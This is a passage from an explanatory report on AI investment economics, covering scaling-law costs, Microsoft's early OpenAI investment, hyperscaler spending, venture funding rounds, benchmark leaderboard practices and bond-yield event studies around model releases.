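N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. As a model's loss approaches E, additional compute reduces it less.

Neither curve measures revenue. Suppose one training run costs $10 million and the next would cost $100 million. The extra $90 million cuts the model's loss by 11%, so each percentage point has to bring in more than $8 million of additional profit to cover the cost. The run after that would cost an extra $900 million, and each point would have to bring in more than $80 million. Bigger runs stay profitable only if each improvement is worth roughly ten times as much as the last. That could happen if, for instance, a model became reliable enough to do work that people already pay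 for, but the curves don't show how low the loss would have to be.

### Microsoft's decision in 2019

Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before the scaling law was published, so the published law can't explain this first large investment. Some of Microsoft's reasoning became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google (Fortune, 2024). Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent the email *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019) to Bill Gates and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, on 12 June, explaining why he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead.

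Scott had seen plenty of public evidence, but he had dismissed the game-playing systems from OpenAI and Google's DeepMind as stunts, which he now called a mistake. Google had also published BERT, a language model that anyone could study, and users could see that automatic sentence completion in Gmail was getting "scarily good".

Microsoft's private evidence was more specific. Its engineers had taken about six months to reproduce the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters, because their infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months, so Scott reckoned it had gained a year to put BERT into products and start on something bigger. Microsoft also tracked how well rival products answered questions, and Google Search had just risen 10 percentage points on one of those measures. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the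 competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

BERT's publication showed rivals what was possible, but only Microsoft knew how hard its own engineers had found it to copy, and therefore how much it would take for the company to catch up. This doesn't look like an information cascade, because Scott was alarmed by his own information. Fear of a rival clearly mattered too, since almost every comparison in the visible text is with Google.

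Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* says the emails revealed the urgency that led to the investment. Nadella's reply suggests that he already favoured the deal when Scott wrote to him. He forwarded Scott's message to the finance chief, Amy Hood, as a good explanation of "why I want us to do this", and added that it was also why Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure teams delivered. The email may have persuaded Hood more than Nadella. Its visible passages contain no estimate of what OpenAI would earn, but most of its four pages are redacted and could contain one.

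### What followed ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Funding, share prices and construction then responded at very different speeds.

| What changed | Date | Time after release |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion | 23 January 2023 | Under 8 weeks |
| Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion, and its shares rose 24% the next day | 24–25 May 2023 | Nearly 6 months |
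| Five large technology companies' capital expenditure rose 51%, after falling 3% in 2023 | 2024 | Over a year |

ChatGPT can't have prompted Microsoft's talks with OpenAI about more funding, although the funding looks like the quickest response to it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that the talks were already advanced. By then Microsoft had worked with OpenAI for three years and could see models that the public could not. ChatGPT may have increased the sum or improved OpenAI's terms, but nobody outside the talks can tell by how much.

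ChatGPT was also a smaller advance in capability than its reception suggests. Its underlying model came from a series that had finished training in early 2022, and developers were already paying to use similar models. The surprise was the demand. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Most of them paid nothing, so these figures showed interest but not yet revenue.

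Nvidia's forecast was better evidence that somebody would spend money. It was 53% above the company's sales in the quarter that had just ended, and analysts had expected almost no growth. The 24% jump in the share price reflects only what investors hadn't already expected. The shares had roughly doubled since the start of the year, helped by general enthusiasm for AI and perhaps by GPT-4, a much stronger model that OpenAI released in March. The orders also can't be a separate cause of the building boom, because many came from companies that were about to build and were an early result of the same decision.

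### Why total spending stayed flat in 2023

Capital expenditure fell 3% overall, but the changes differed greatly between companies. In Wachter and Wachter's figures, Amazon's spending fell by $11 billion, mainly because it had finished a rapid expansion of its warehouses and delivery network. The other four companies together spent about 7% more than in 2022. Microsoft and Oracle each raised their spending by $4 billion, but their financial years ended too soon to include most of any response to ChatGPT.

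A company could also buy more AI chips and fewer ordinary servers without changing its total spending. Nvidia's forecast implied about $15 billion a year in extra sales, only a tenth of what the five companies spent in 2023, and Nvidia had many other customers. Total spending could therefore stay flat while companies moved rapidly into AI.

Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four neoclouds spent $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, on top of the five companies' totals. When a hyperscaler rents capacity from a neocloud, it records the rent as an operating expense, so its own capital expenditure doesn't rise.

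Limited supply also delayed spending. In September 2023 the chairman of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, attributed the chip shortage to limited capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and expected the constraint to last about 18 months. Data centres take even longer to plan and build. Part of the delay between ChatGPT's release and the 2024 figures probably came from companies that had already decided to spend but were waiting for deliveries.

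### Why it rose in 2024

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each increased capital expenditure by between 57% and 66% in 2024, and Meta by 39%. Oracle's fell, but its 2024 financial year ended in May. The US Federal Reserve kept its interest rate above 5% until September 2024, and the largest companies paid for most of the construction with their own cash, so credit was not the reason for the increases.

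The four rivals raised their budgets together, as they would if each were trying to pre-empt the others. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. An executive who believes this will build before demand is certain. But the companies also sold cloud services to many of the same kinds of customers, so a rise in real orders would also have led them to raise their budgets together.

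The timing suggests that demand and rivalry, rather than capability alone, drove the rise in spending. Strong language models had existed since GPT-3 in 2020, and the two scaling-law papers had explained how to improve them, but neither the models nor the papers had set off a comparable rise. After ChatGPT, executives had evidence that the public wanted such models and that a competitor might win those users first. Capability still mattered, because a worse chatbot would not have kept its users, and GPT-4 soon gave businesses more reason to pay. Since these events came within six months of one another, yearly spending totals can't show how much each contributed. At most, the totals support the conclusion that ChatGPT brought forward spending that some companies, especially Microsoft, had already begun to plan.

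### Compute as a measure of capability

As spending grew, compute became a common shorthand for capability, since outsiders can estimate a company's chip supply more easily than they can test its unreleased models. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 training operations as a threshold for identifying frontier models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work on the 2020 scaling law, gave reasons to distrust compute as a measure of capability. Both co-founded Anthropic and still work there.

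In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published the loss Anthropic's models reached after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the statement by 机器之心, reports that Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress was the main source of recent capability gains. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had needed less than 10^26 operations.

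The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold. The statement also supported a legal threshold ten times lower, which Anthropic was promoting. But McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so the disclosure is hard to explain as simple self-interest.

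Loss is also an incomplete measure, because after pretraining labs use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. The table uses figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

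| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores were 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. An investor who ranked OpenAI's models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first. The relationship between loss and capability hasn't been steady over time either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. According to 机器之心, the capability index did not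 speed up nearly as much.

### What this means for investors in compute

A single training run is now a small part of what AI companies spend. As a rough illustration, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $210 million if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. The five largest builders plan to spend several thousand times as much in 2026, so most of their capacity must serve other purposes, such as answering customers, running experiments, producing training data and doing work unrelated to AI.

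For an investor in a lab, low training compute is good because it reduces costs, but it also means a rival with the same methods could catch up for less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $600 million today would cost $100 million next year and less than $17 million the year after, so a lab would quickly lose a lead that rested only on having spent more on training.

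Chips may still be a good investment. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it to find better algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means what researchers use for experiments. Under this model, doubling compute would speed up progress by 37% with the same staff. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

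Better algorithms can also make large amounts of compute more valuable. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If many techniques work this way, the split between gains from algorithms and gains from compute is partly arbitrary, because a lab without the compute would miss most of the benefit.

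Owners of data centres therefore need to know how fast total use will grow, as owners of fibre did when better equipment multiplied the capacity of every strand. The size of the latest training run is a poor guide to that growth. Figures on how much compute labs use for research and how much their paying customers use would be more informative, but labs rarely publish them.

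## Venture rounds for AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Before agreeing to a price, a venture investor can ask a lab for unpublished usage figures, and may also see its accounts, call its customers and perhaps try an unreleased model. Venture investors therefore probably depend less on public test scores than share traders do. But the most popular companies can raise money so quickly that investors have little time to check anything, and then who else is investing matters a good deal.

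### Investing in hot markets

Economists have mostly studied how venture firms respond to the stock market, because share listings are easier to count than technical advances. In *Venture capital investment cycles*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2008) examined American venture investments from 1975 to 1998 to see which firms put more money into an industry when public signals improved, for example when more of its companies were going public. Firms with the most experience in that industry increased their investment more than newcomers or firms with long experience elsewhere. The extra investments did not do significantly worse than others.

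Experienced venture firms responded more than newcomers, who had the most to learn from copying others. Gompers and colleagues therefore think that the firms were responding sensibly to better opportunities, not mainly copying one another. However, experienced firms can also expand faster because they have more money and hear about more deals. The data end in 1998, before the worst of the dot-com boom.

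*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. It measured how hot the market was by the number of other start-ups that got their first money in the same quarter. Start-ups first funded in a busy quarter (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20% for those first funded in a quiet one (the 25th percentile). But among start-ups that eventually went public, those from busy quarters were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

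Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors took more risk in hot markets, because bad investments would have produced more failures without bigger successes. The same firms changed what they invested in, so an influx of inexperienced investors can't explain the whole pattern. However, only the experienced firms had clearly bigger successes in hot markets.

It is less clear whether the extra risk raised investors' returns. An additional $54 million is roughly 17% of the average value at listing. If the chance of going public fell in proportion to the chance of avoiding bankruptcy, which dropped from 80% to 65%, the bigger successes would not quite make up for the additional failures. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf did not have the data to calculate returns properly.

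Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also tried to separate the effect of money from the effect of better ideas. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so venture funds tend to raise more when buyout funds do. Buyout funds mostly buy established businesses, so their fundraising should have little to do with new technology. The researchers used the money that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier to predict venture activity, and the predicted part was linked even more strongly to risky investments than venture activity as a whole. One likely reason is that start-ups can raise their next round more easily in a hot market, which lets investors take a chance on unusual ideas. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, reviews later research on how booms change which companies get money,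 regardless of the opportunities available.

If this holds for AI, many of the start-ups funded in 2026 will fail, but that won't prove investors chose foolishly. The comparison is much weaker for frontier labs, because Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied first investments in young companies, not rounds of $10 billion or more.

### Common information or copying

When ten funds invest in AI coding companies in the same month, a list of deals doesn't show whether they were copying one another or had all tried the same new model.

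*Herd Behavior in Venture Capital Market* (2021) uses 24,204 Chinese investments from 2001 to 2017 to distinguish funds copying each other from funds responding to the same good news. It compares the growth in each industry's venture deals with the average across industries, and counts an unusually large gap as herding. The gaps were larger in industries whose listed companies had high market values relative to their assets, which the study interprets as a shared response to good news and not herding in the strict sense. They were also larger in industries with little previous investment, where funds knew less and had more reason to copy. Funds that herded were less likely to sell their stakes through a listing or a takeover.

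Small starting numbers may partly explain the second result. An industry with two past deals needs two more to double its total, while one with a thousand needs another thousand, so small industries will often show extreme growth without any copying.

Experiments can give clearer evidence, because the researcher decides what each investor sees. *Following in the Footsteps of Others* (Wesemann Lekkas, Antretter and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 469 members of angel groups, who invest their own money in start-ups, and an experiment in which 367 people judged hypothetical investments. The angel-group members copied new investors whose decisions were easy to see. They paid too little attention to whether the company's existing investors, who knew it better, were putting in more money. The paper reports that the experiment supported the same conclusions. Experienced investors copied less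 overall and were choosier about whom they copied. Nobody has run such an experiment on the few dozen people who decide the largest AI rounds.

Daher and Chahine (2025), in *Do portfolio companies learn from their peers?*, find that start-ups notice how much their most successful peers have raised and negotiate larger rounds for themselves. Round sizes can therefore rise across an industry even if investors don't copy one another.

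### How much money went to AI

AI's share of global venture money was just under a fifth in 2023, about a third in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to the data company Crunchbase. *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026), from the consultancy Bain, gives far lower shares for the same years: 7%, 15% and a little over a quarter. Both sources show very fast growth, and their figures probably differ because they define AI companies differently. PitchBook, another data company, includes the payments company Stripe and the expense-software company Ramp under "AI & machine learning", alongside OpenAI. Part of the increase may come from ordinary software companies that have added AI features or changed how they describe themselves.

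In the first quarter of 2026, investors put about $300 billion into start-ups worldwide, and about 80% of it went to AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo together took about 65% of the total. By the third quarter, the total had fallen to $159 billion, of which AI companies received $102 billion, or 64%, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), which uses Crunchbase's figures. That was 25% less than in the second quarter, but the money was spread more widely. A record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each, up from 14 in the first quarter, and together they took about a third of the total.

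The accounting firm KPMG has a different total for the third quarter, $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Totals also change as late reports arrive. In October 2025, Reuters used Crunchbase data to put AI's share of that year's third-quarter funding at 46%, while Crunchbase's 2026 comparison implies 50%.

*Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) provides PitchBook's own figures for the United States. The dollar amounts in the last column are calculated from its percentages for 2024 and 2025.

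| US venture deals | Total, $ billion | Estimated number of deals | Rounds under $100 million, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 358.6 | 19,699 | – |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 15,475 | – |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 15,407 | 94 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 16,348 | 106 |
| First half of 2026 | 412.7 | 9,646 | 51 |

Smaller rounds fell from 43.8% of the money in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026, but smaller companies still raised about as much in dollars as before. Funding for companies outside AI also held steady, at about $29 billion a quarter in the first three quarters of 2025 and $28 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026. The giant rounds came mostly on top of ordinary venture investment. *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025) had suggested this, because large technology companies supplied much of the money for the biggest deals.

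The trend in the number of deals is less clear. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports a worldwide fall over the first three quarters. But the US count for the first half of 2026 was 18% above half of 2025's total, and first-time rounds were on course for a record. Deals may have fallen mainly outside the United States, or the global count may leave out small deals that companies report late, for which PitchBook adds an estimate.

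Even an accurate total for a funding round can exaggerate how much new money a company receives. Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026 included $15 billion that investors had already promised. Stanford and colleagues write that the headline valuation is usually based on the highest price in a round and some investors pay less.

### What the large rounds followed

The table compares rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic with each company's annualised revenue, which is recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve or a similar measure. Most of the revenue figures come from the companies themselves, and some date from a few months before the round.

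| Round announced | Raised, $ billion | Valuation including the new money, $ billion | Annualised revenue, $ billion | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | 6.6 | 157 | 3.6 | 44 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | 40 | 300 | about 6 | about 50 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 122 | 852 | 24 | 36 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 3.5 | 61.5 | about 1 | about 60 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | 13 | 183 | over 5 | under 37 |
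| Anthropic, February 2026 | 30 | 380 | 14 | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | 965 | over 30 | under 32 |

Between March 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose nearly 16-fold while its revenue rose about 30-fold. Investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue, so revenue growth can account for the whole increase in valuation without any rise in enthusiasm. Even so, the price was not low, because a company worth 30 times its revenue must keep growing for years to justify it.

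Anthropic's rounds also followed new models, though the timing could be a coincidence. Anthropic announced its March 2025 round a week after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its September round four weeks after Claude Opus 4.1, and its February 2026 round a week after Claude Opus 4.6. But it released models so often that nearly half of all days in that period fell within 30 days after a release. All three rounds would fall within 30 days after a release by chance about one time in nine.

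Investors had also agreed on roughly the final valuation before each of those releases. News reports put Anthropic's valuation at $60 billion in January 2025, $170 billion that July and $350 billion in January 2026. The last figure matched the valuation, excluding the new money, that Anthropic announced in February. The size of the round did change, growing from a reported $10 billion to $30 billion, but it had reportedly doubled by late January, before Opus 4.6 came out. Reports of talks for OpenAI's $40 billion round likewise appeared in January 2025, four weeks before GPT-4.5 came out.

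Investors may have seen the new models early, and they already knew the previous ones. Capability also affects price through revenue, because businesses pay for models that do useful work. But the dates rule out the simplest account, in which a lab publishes a record score and investors respond by offering a higher price.

Stanford attributes much AI investment to "investor envy and fear of missing out" and thinks the market is probably in a bubble. The evidence is a steep rise in prices and a market divided into AI and everything else, but both would also appear if AI companies simply had much better prospects. Fear of missing out may better explain why a round triples in size at an unchanged price. By mid-2026 both companies had filed confidentially to list their shares, so late investors could also hope to sell fairly soon.

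### Billions without a product

Some labs have raised money without revenue or benchmark scores. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. By then it had released no product and published no benchmark results. In the third quarter of 2026 it raised $5 billion more, tying with the data-software company Databricks for the quarter's largest round. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, also before it had a product.

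Investors were presumably judging the founders. Sutskever had helped build some of the most important systems in modern machine learning. That record is some evidence of ability, but he did the work with other colleagues and other companies' compute. Investors in self-driving cars had similarly backed Aurora for its well-known founders despite its poor test figures.

A $32 billion valuation can make sense even if the company is likely to fail. Suppose an investor wants an expected return of 20% a year for five years and gives the company a 10% chance of success. If it succeeded, the company would have to be worth about $800 billion, or more if it issued new shares in the meantime. Anthropic, founded in 2021, passed that value in about five years. But the 10% is a guess, and outsiders have little reason to revise it while a lab publishes nothing. Other investors may then give too much weight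 to a respected lead investor's decision, as in an information cascade.

These rounds show that a company can raise billions without any evidence of its own capability. But strong results at one lab seem to raise the valuations of other companies that could plausibly repeat them. Safe Superintelligence could hardly have been worth $32 billion if OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had not already worked.

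### Investors who are also suppliers

Alphabet and Nvidia, which both sell AI computing, were among Safe Superintelligence's investors. Suppliers play a much bigger part in funding the largest labs. Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion to OpenAI's round in early 2026, about two thirds of the final $122 billion. Amazon would pay $15 billion at first and the rest only if OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in total in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips.

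For example, a cloud company might pay $10 billion for 2% of a lab, which values the lab at $500 billion. The lab spends all of it on computing from the cloud company, which costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. The cloud company has in effect paid $6 billion for its 2%, which would value the lab at $300 billion. It can therefore agree to a price that a purely financial investor would refuse.

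This discount depends on the cloud company having spare computing capacity. If it could have sold that capacity to another customer for $10 billion, the stake cost it $10 billion. Compute was scarce in 2026, so the discount on recent deals was probably small, but it would grow if demand weakened. Suppliers would then have more reason to support high valuations just as other investors began to doubt them.

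Stanford describes the result as a "somewhat circular economy" of chip makers, labs and hyperscalers, but the suppliers' investments cover only part of what the labs have agreed to buy. Anthropic promised to buy twice as much from Microsoft as Microsoft and Nvidia together promised to invest, and OpenAI's new commitment to Amazon was twice Amazon's investment. The labs must get the rest from customers or other investors. If they can't, the supplier may lose both its investment and the sales it built data centres for.

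A cloud company's investment in an AI lab is informative in that the company can see how quickly the lab's use of its computing is growing, but the company also has an interest in keeping a large customer in business. The lab's purchases appear in the cloud company's contracted revenue, which share traders may take as independent proof of demand for AI, even though the cloud company helped pay for those purchases.

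### How money affects the scores

A high ranking can help a lab attract customers, staff and investors, so labs have good reason to optimize for it. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard run by LMArena, ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., April 2025) found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

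Choosing the highest of many ratings inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions are each rated with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A small lab that submits one version doesn't get this increase.

Large companies also received more data from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together got less than 30%. The researchers also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data, and the largest amount raised its win rate on a related test from about 24% to 50%. The model may have improved mainly at answering the kinds of questions Arena users ask.

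LMArena disputed some of the calculations and said that any developer could test privately. It also argued that a company may reasonably release whichever version users like best. That defence is fair if the company releases the version it tested. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a second-place Arena score from an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said after leaving the company that the team had used different versions for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit".

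At the end of that April, after the embarrassment, Meta raised its planned capital expenditure for 2025 from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI laboratory. A weak result can apparently lead a rich company to spend more to catch up.

LMArena responded to the Llama 4 episode by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons, ranking the downloadable version and tightening its rules. It also began adjusting its main ranking for the length and formatting of answers, since users tend to prefer long, neatly arranged ones. It then became a venture-backed company, raising $100 million in May 2025 at a reported $600 million valuation and $150 million in January 2026 at $1.7 billion. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, a lead investor in the first round,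 also owns shares in OpenAI and other labs that LMArena ranks. This is a clear conflict of interest, though there is no evidence that it changed any ranking.

Tests can mislead investors even when nobody games them. Dominguez summarises an October 2026 analysis in which the venture firm Contrary reports scoring defects in 45.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Contrary advises giving more weight to expert judgment and actual use than to headline scores. Some usage figures are public. Ramp, whose customers' payments show which AI services they buy, found that 43.8% of businesses were paying Anthropic in September 2026 and 40.6% were paying OpenAI. The share of businesses paying for any AI was still rising, but the amount each spent had begun to level off.

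## What bond yields did around thirty model releases

Venture prices change only when a company sells shares, so they are a poor measure of how investors reacted to any one model. Government bonds trade all day at public prices, and economists have used them to study the reaction to model releases in general. They found that yields moved in the opposite direction to what standard theory predicts for good news about growth. A later study found that yields moved in the predicted direction around releases of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

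### How an event study works

An event study compares prices around dated events with what they would probably have been otherwise. The researcher picks the events by a rule that doesn't depend on how prices moved, then sets a window around each one. The window has to be long enough to capture leaks and slow reactions. Nvidia's record fall, for example, came a week after the release of DeepSeek R1. But a longer window includes more unrelated news. The researcher averages the price changes across all the windows and compares the result with changes around ordinary dates.

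Averaging across releases matters because unrelated news usually moves yields more than a model release does. Suppose other news typically moves a bond's yield by 30 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the window around a release. A 10-point effect would be undetectable from one release. Over 30 independent releases, the typical error in the average falls to about 5.5 points, so a 10-point effect would be barely detectable.

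Andrews and Farboodi applied this method to US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and extended their data in a July 2026 version. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures, so yields fall when prices rise. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $67.56 at a yield of 4% and $68.21 at 3.9%.

Andrews and Farboodi chose government bonds because a share price depends on both the profits investors expect and the value they put today on money they will receive later. A Treasury bond pays the same number of dollars whether or not AI companies make money, so a change in its price mostly reflects a change in how investors value future money. Andrews and Farboodi also studied TIPS, Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation.

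In standard theory, people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People also save less if they think their savings may never matter, because AI might kill everyone or make everything so abundant that nobody needs money. Uncertainty has the opposite effect, since people save more as a precaution. In a simplified version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the yield on a safe bond after inflation is roughly

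yield ≈ ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²hσ²

Here ρ is impatience, γ is risk aversion, g is expected annual growth in consumption, and σ² measures uncertainty about that growth. The bond matures in h years, and δ is the annual probability of an event that makes savings irrelevant. If γ is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the yield by two percentage points. A release that made investors expect faster growth should therefore push yields up.

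### Yields fell around the releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four labs whose models most often ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. They used 30 release dates for major updates to the labs' main models between November 2022 and December 2025. Bond yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities, compared with their level 30 trading days before a release. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower when the study window ended six weeks after it.

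Some outsiders see models before release. The evaluation group METR, for instance, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Leaks from such outsiders could explain part of the early fall in yields, but it began two or three weeks before release, which is a long time for a leak, and something else might have been lowering yields.

The windows overlap a great deal, since thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to more than twice the number of trading days in the whole period. For example, 6 August 2025 was the day after the release of Claude Opus 4.1 and the day before the release of GPT-5. Andrews and Farboodi treat the change in yields on such a day as the sum of a typical "day after" effect and a typical "day before" effect, and estimate the effects for all days together. This fully corrects for the overlap only if releases have similar effects that add up.

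A permutation test measured how easily chance could produce the result. A computer drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases, and repeated the whole calculation for each set. If releases don't affect yields and their timing within a year is random, the real result should look like one of these 5,000. For ten-year Treasuries, it was more extreme than over 99% of them when the window was 15 trading days on either side of a release, and more extreme than about 96% when it was 30 days. Checking many maturities will turn up a few striking results by luck. After a correction for this, the probability of a result at least this extreme under those assumptions was 3.9% for the shorter window and 13.2% for the longer one.

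Release dates aren't quite random, because labs may hurry to respond to a rival. A second test therefore kept the dates fixed and shifted the whole yield series backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This test needs later data, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025. The corrected probabilities were 8% and 15%. The evidence for a reaction is fairly good over the shorter window and weak over the longer one.

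Andrews and Farboodi then tried to separate good news from bad. They used the forecasting site Metaculus, where people predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on several knowledge tests. The median predicted date moved earlier for 17 of the releases and later for 13. Yields fell significantly around the 17, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.04, but did not change significantly around the other 13.

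A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. It is better to check whether yields fell most when forecasts moved earliest. They tended to over the shorter window, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was only 0.15 over the longer window, which chance could easily produce.

With so few events, other news could still have affected the results. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4, and frightened investors often buy Treasuries, which lowers yields. Leaving out any one date made little difference to Andrews and Farboodi's estimates. Leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates made the estimates statistically insignificant, although they still showed a fall in yields.

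Zheng, Chung and colleagues, students at Harvard, examined 19 AI announcements and found that yields fell by up to 51 basis points around early ones such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. By the time of Gemini 2.5 in 2025, the changes were insignificant. The students suggest that investors had come to expect progress, but acknowledge that the early announcements coincided with the bank's collapse and with news from the Federal Reserve. Andrews and Farboodi still find falls in 2025 around releases that brought forecasts forward. The students looked at only five trading days on either side of each announcement, so they would have missed much of a fall that began two or three weeks before a release.

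Even if the reaction is real, it hardly changes the cost of building. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the 17 releases, but a drop of ten basis points would save a company only $100 million a year on $100 billion of debt. Wachter and Wachter give a formula for how much capital AI companies want. Under their assumptions of a 15% required return and 25% annual depreciation, lowering the required return by ten basis points raises desired capital by less than 0.4%.

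### The opposite result for open-weight models

All four labs in the main sample keep their leading models closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight releases from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others, for a total of 47 models, 24 closed and 23 open. Yields fell by about ten basis points around the median closed release and rose by about ten around the median open one. After adjusting for overlapping windows, 30-year yields were down 17.6 basis points 15 trading days after a closed release and up 12.8 after an open one.

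| | Andrews and Farboodi | Björkegren |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2022 to December 2025 | November 2022 to August 2025 |
| Sample | 30 dates, closed models | 47 models, about half open-weight |
| All releases together | Yields fell | No clear change |
| Closed and open releases | Main sample has only closed models | Yields fell around closed, rose around open |
| Forecasts moved earlier or later | Clear fall only where forecasts moved earlier | No clear difference |

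The papers disagree about the average effect of all releases mostly because their samples differ. If closed and open releases have opposite effects, mixing them in equal numbers gives an average near zero. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell where forecasts moved earlier, though with less statistical significance. This doesn't test Björkegren's claim, because closed models still made up about two thirds of the larger sample and Andrews and Farboodi did not estimate the effect of open models separately.

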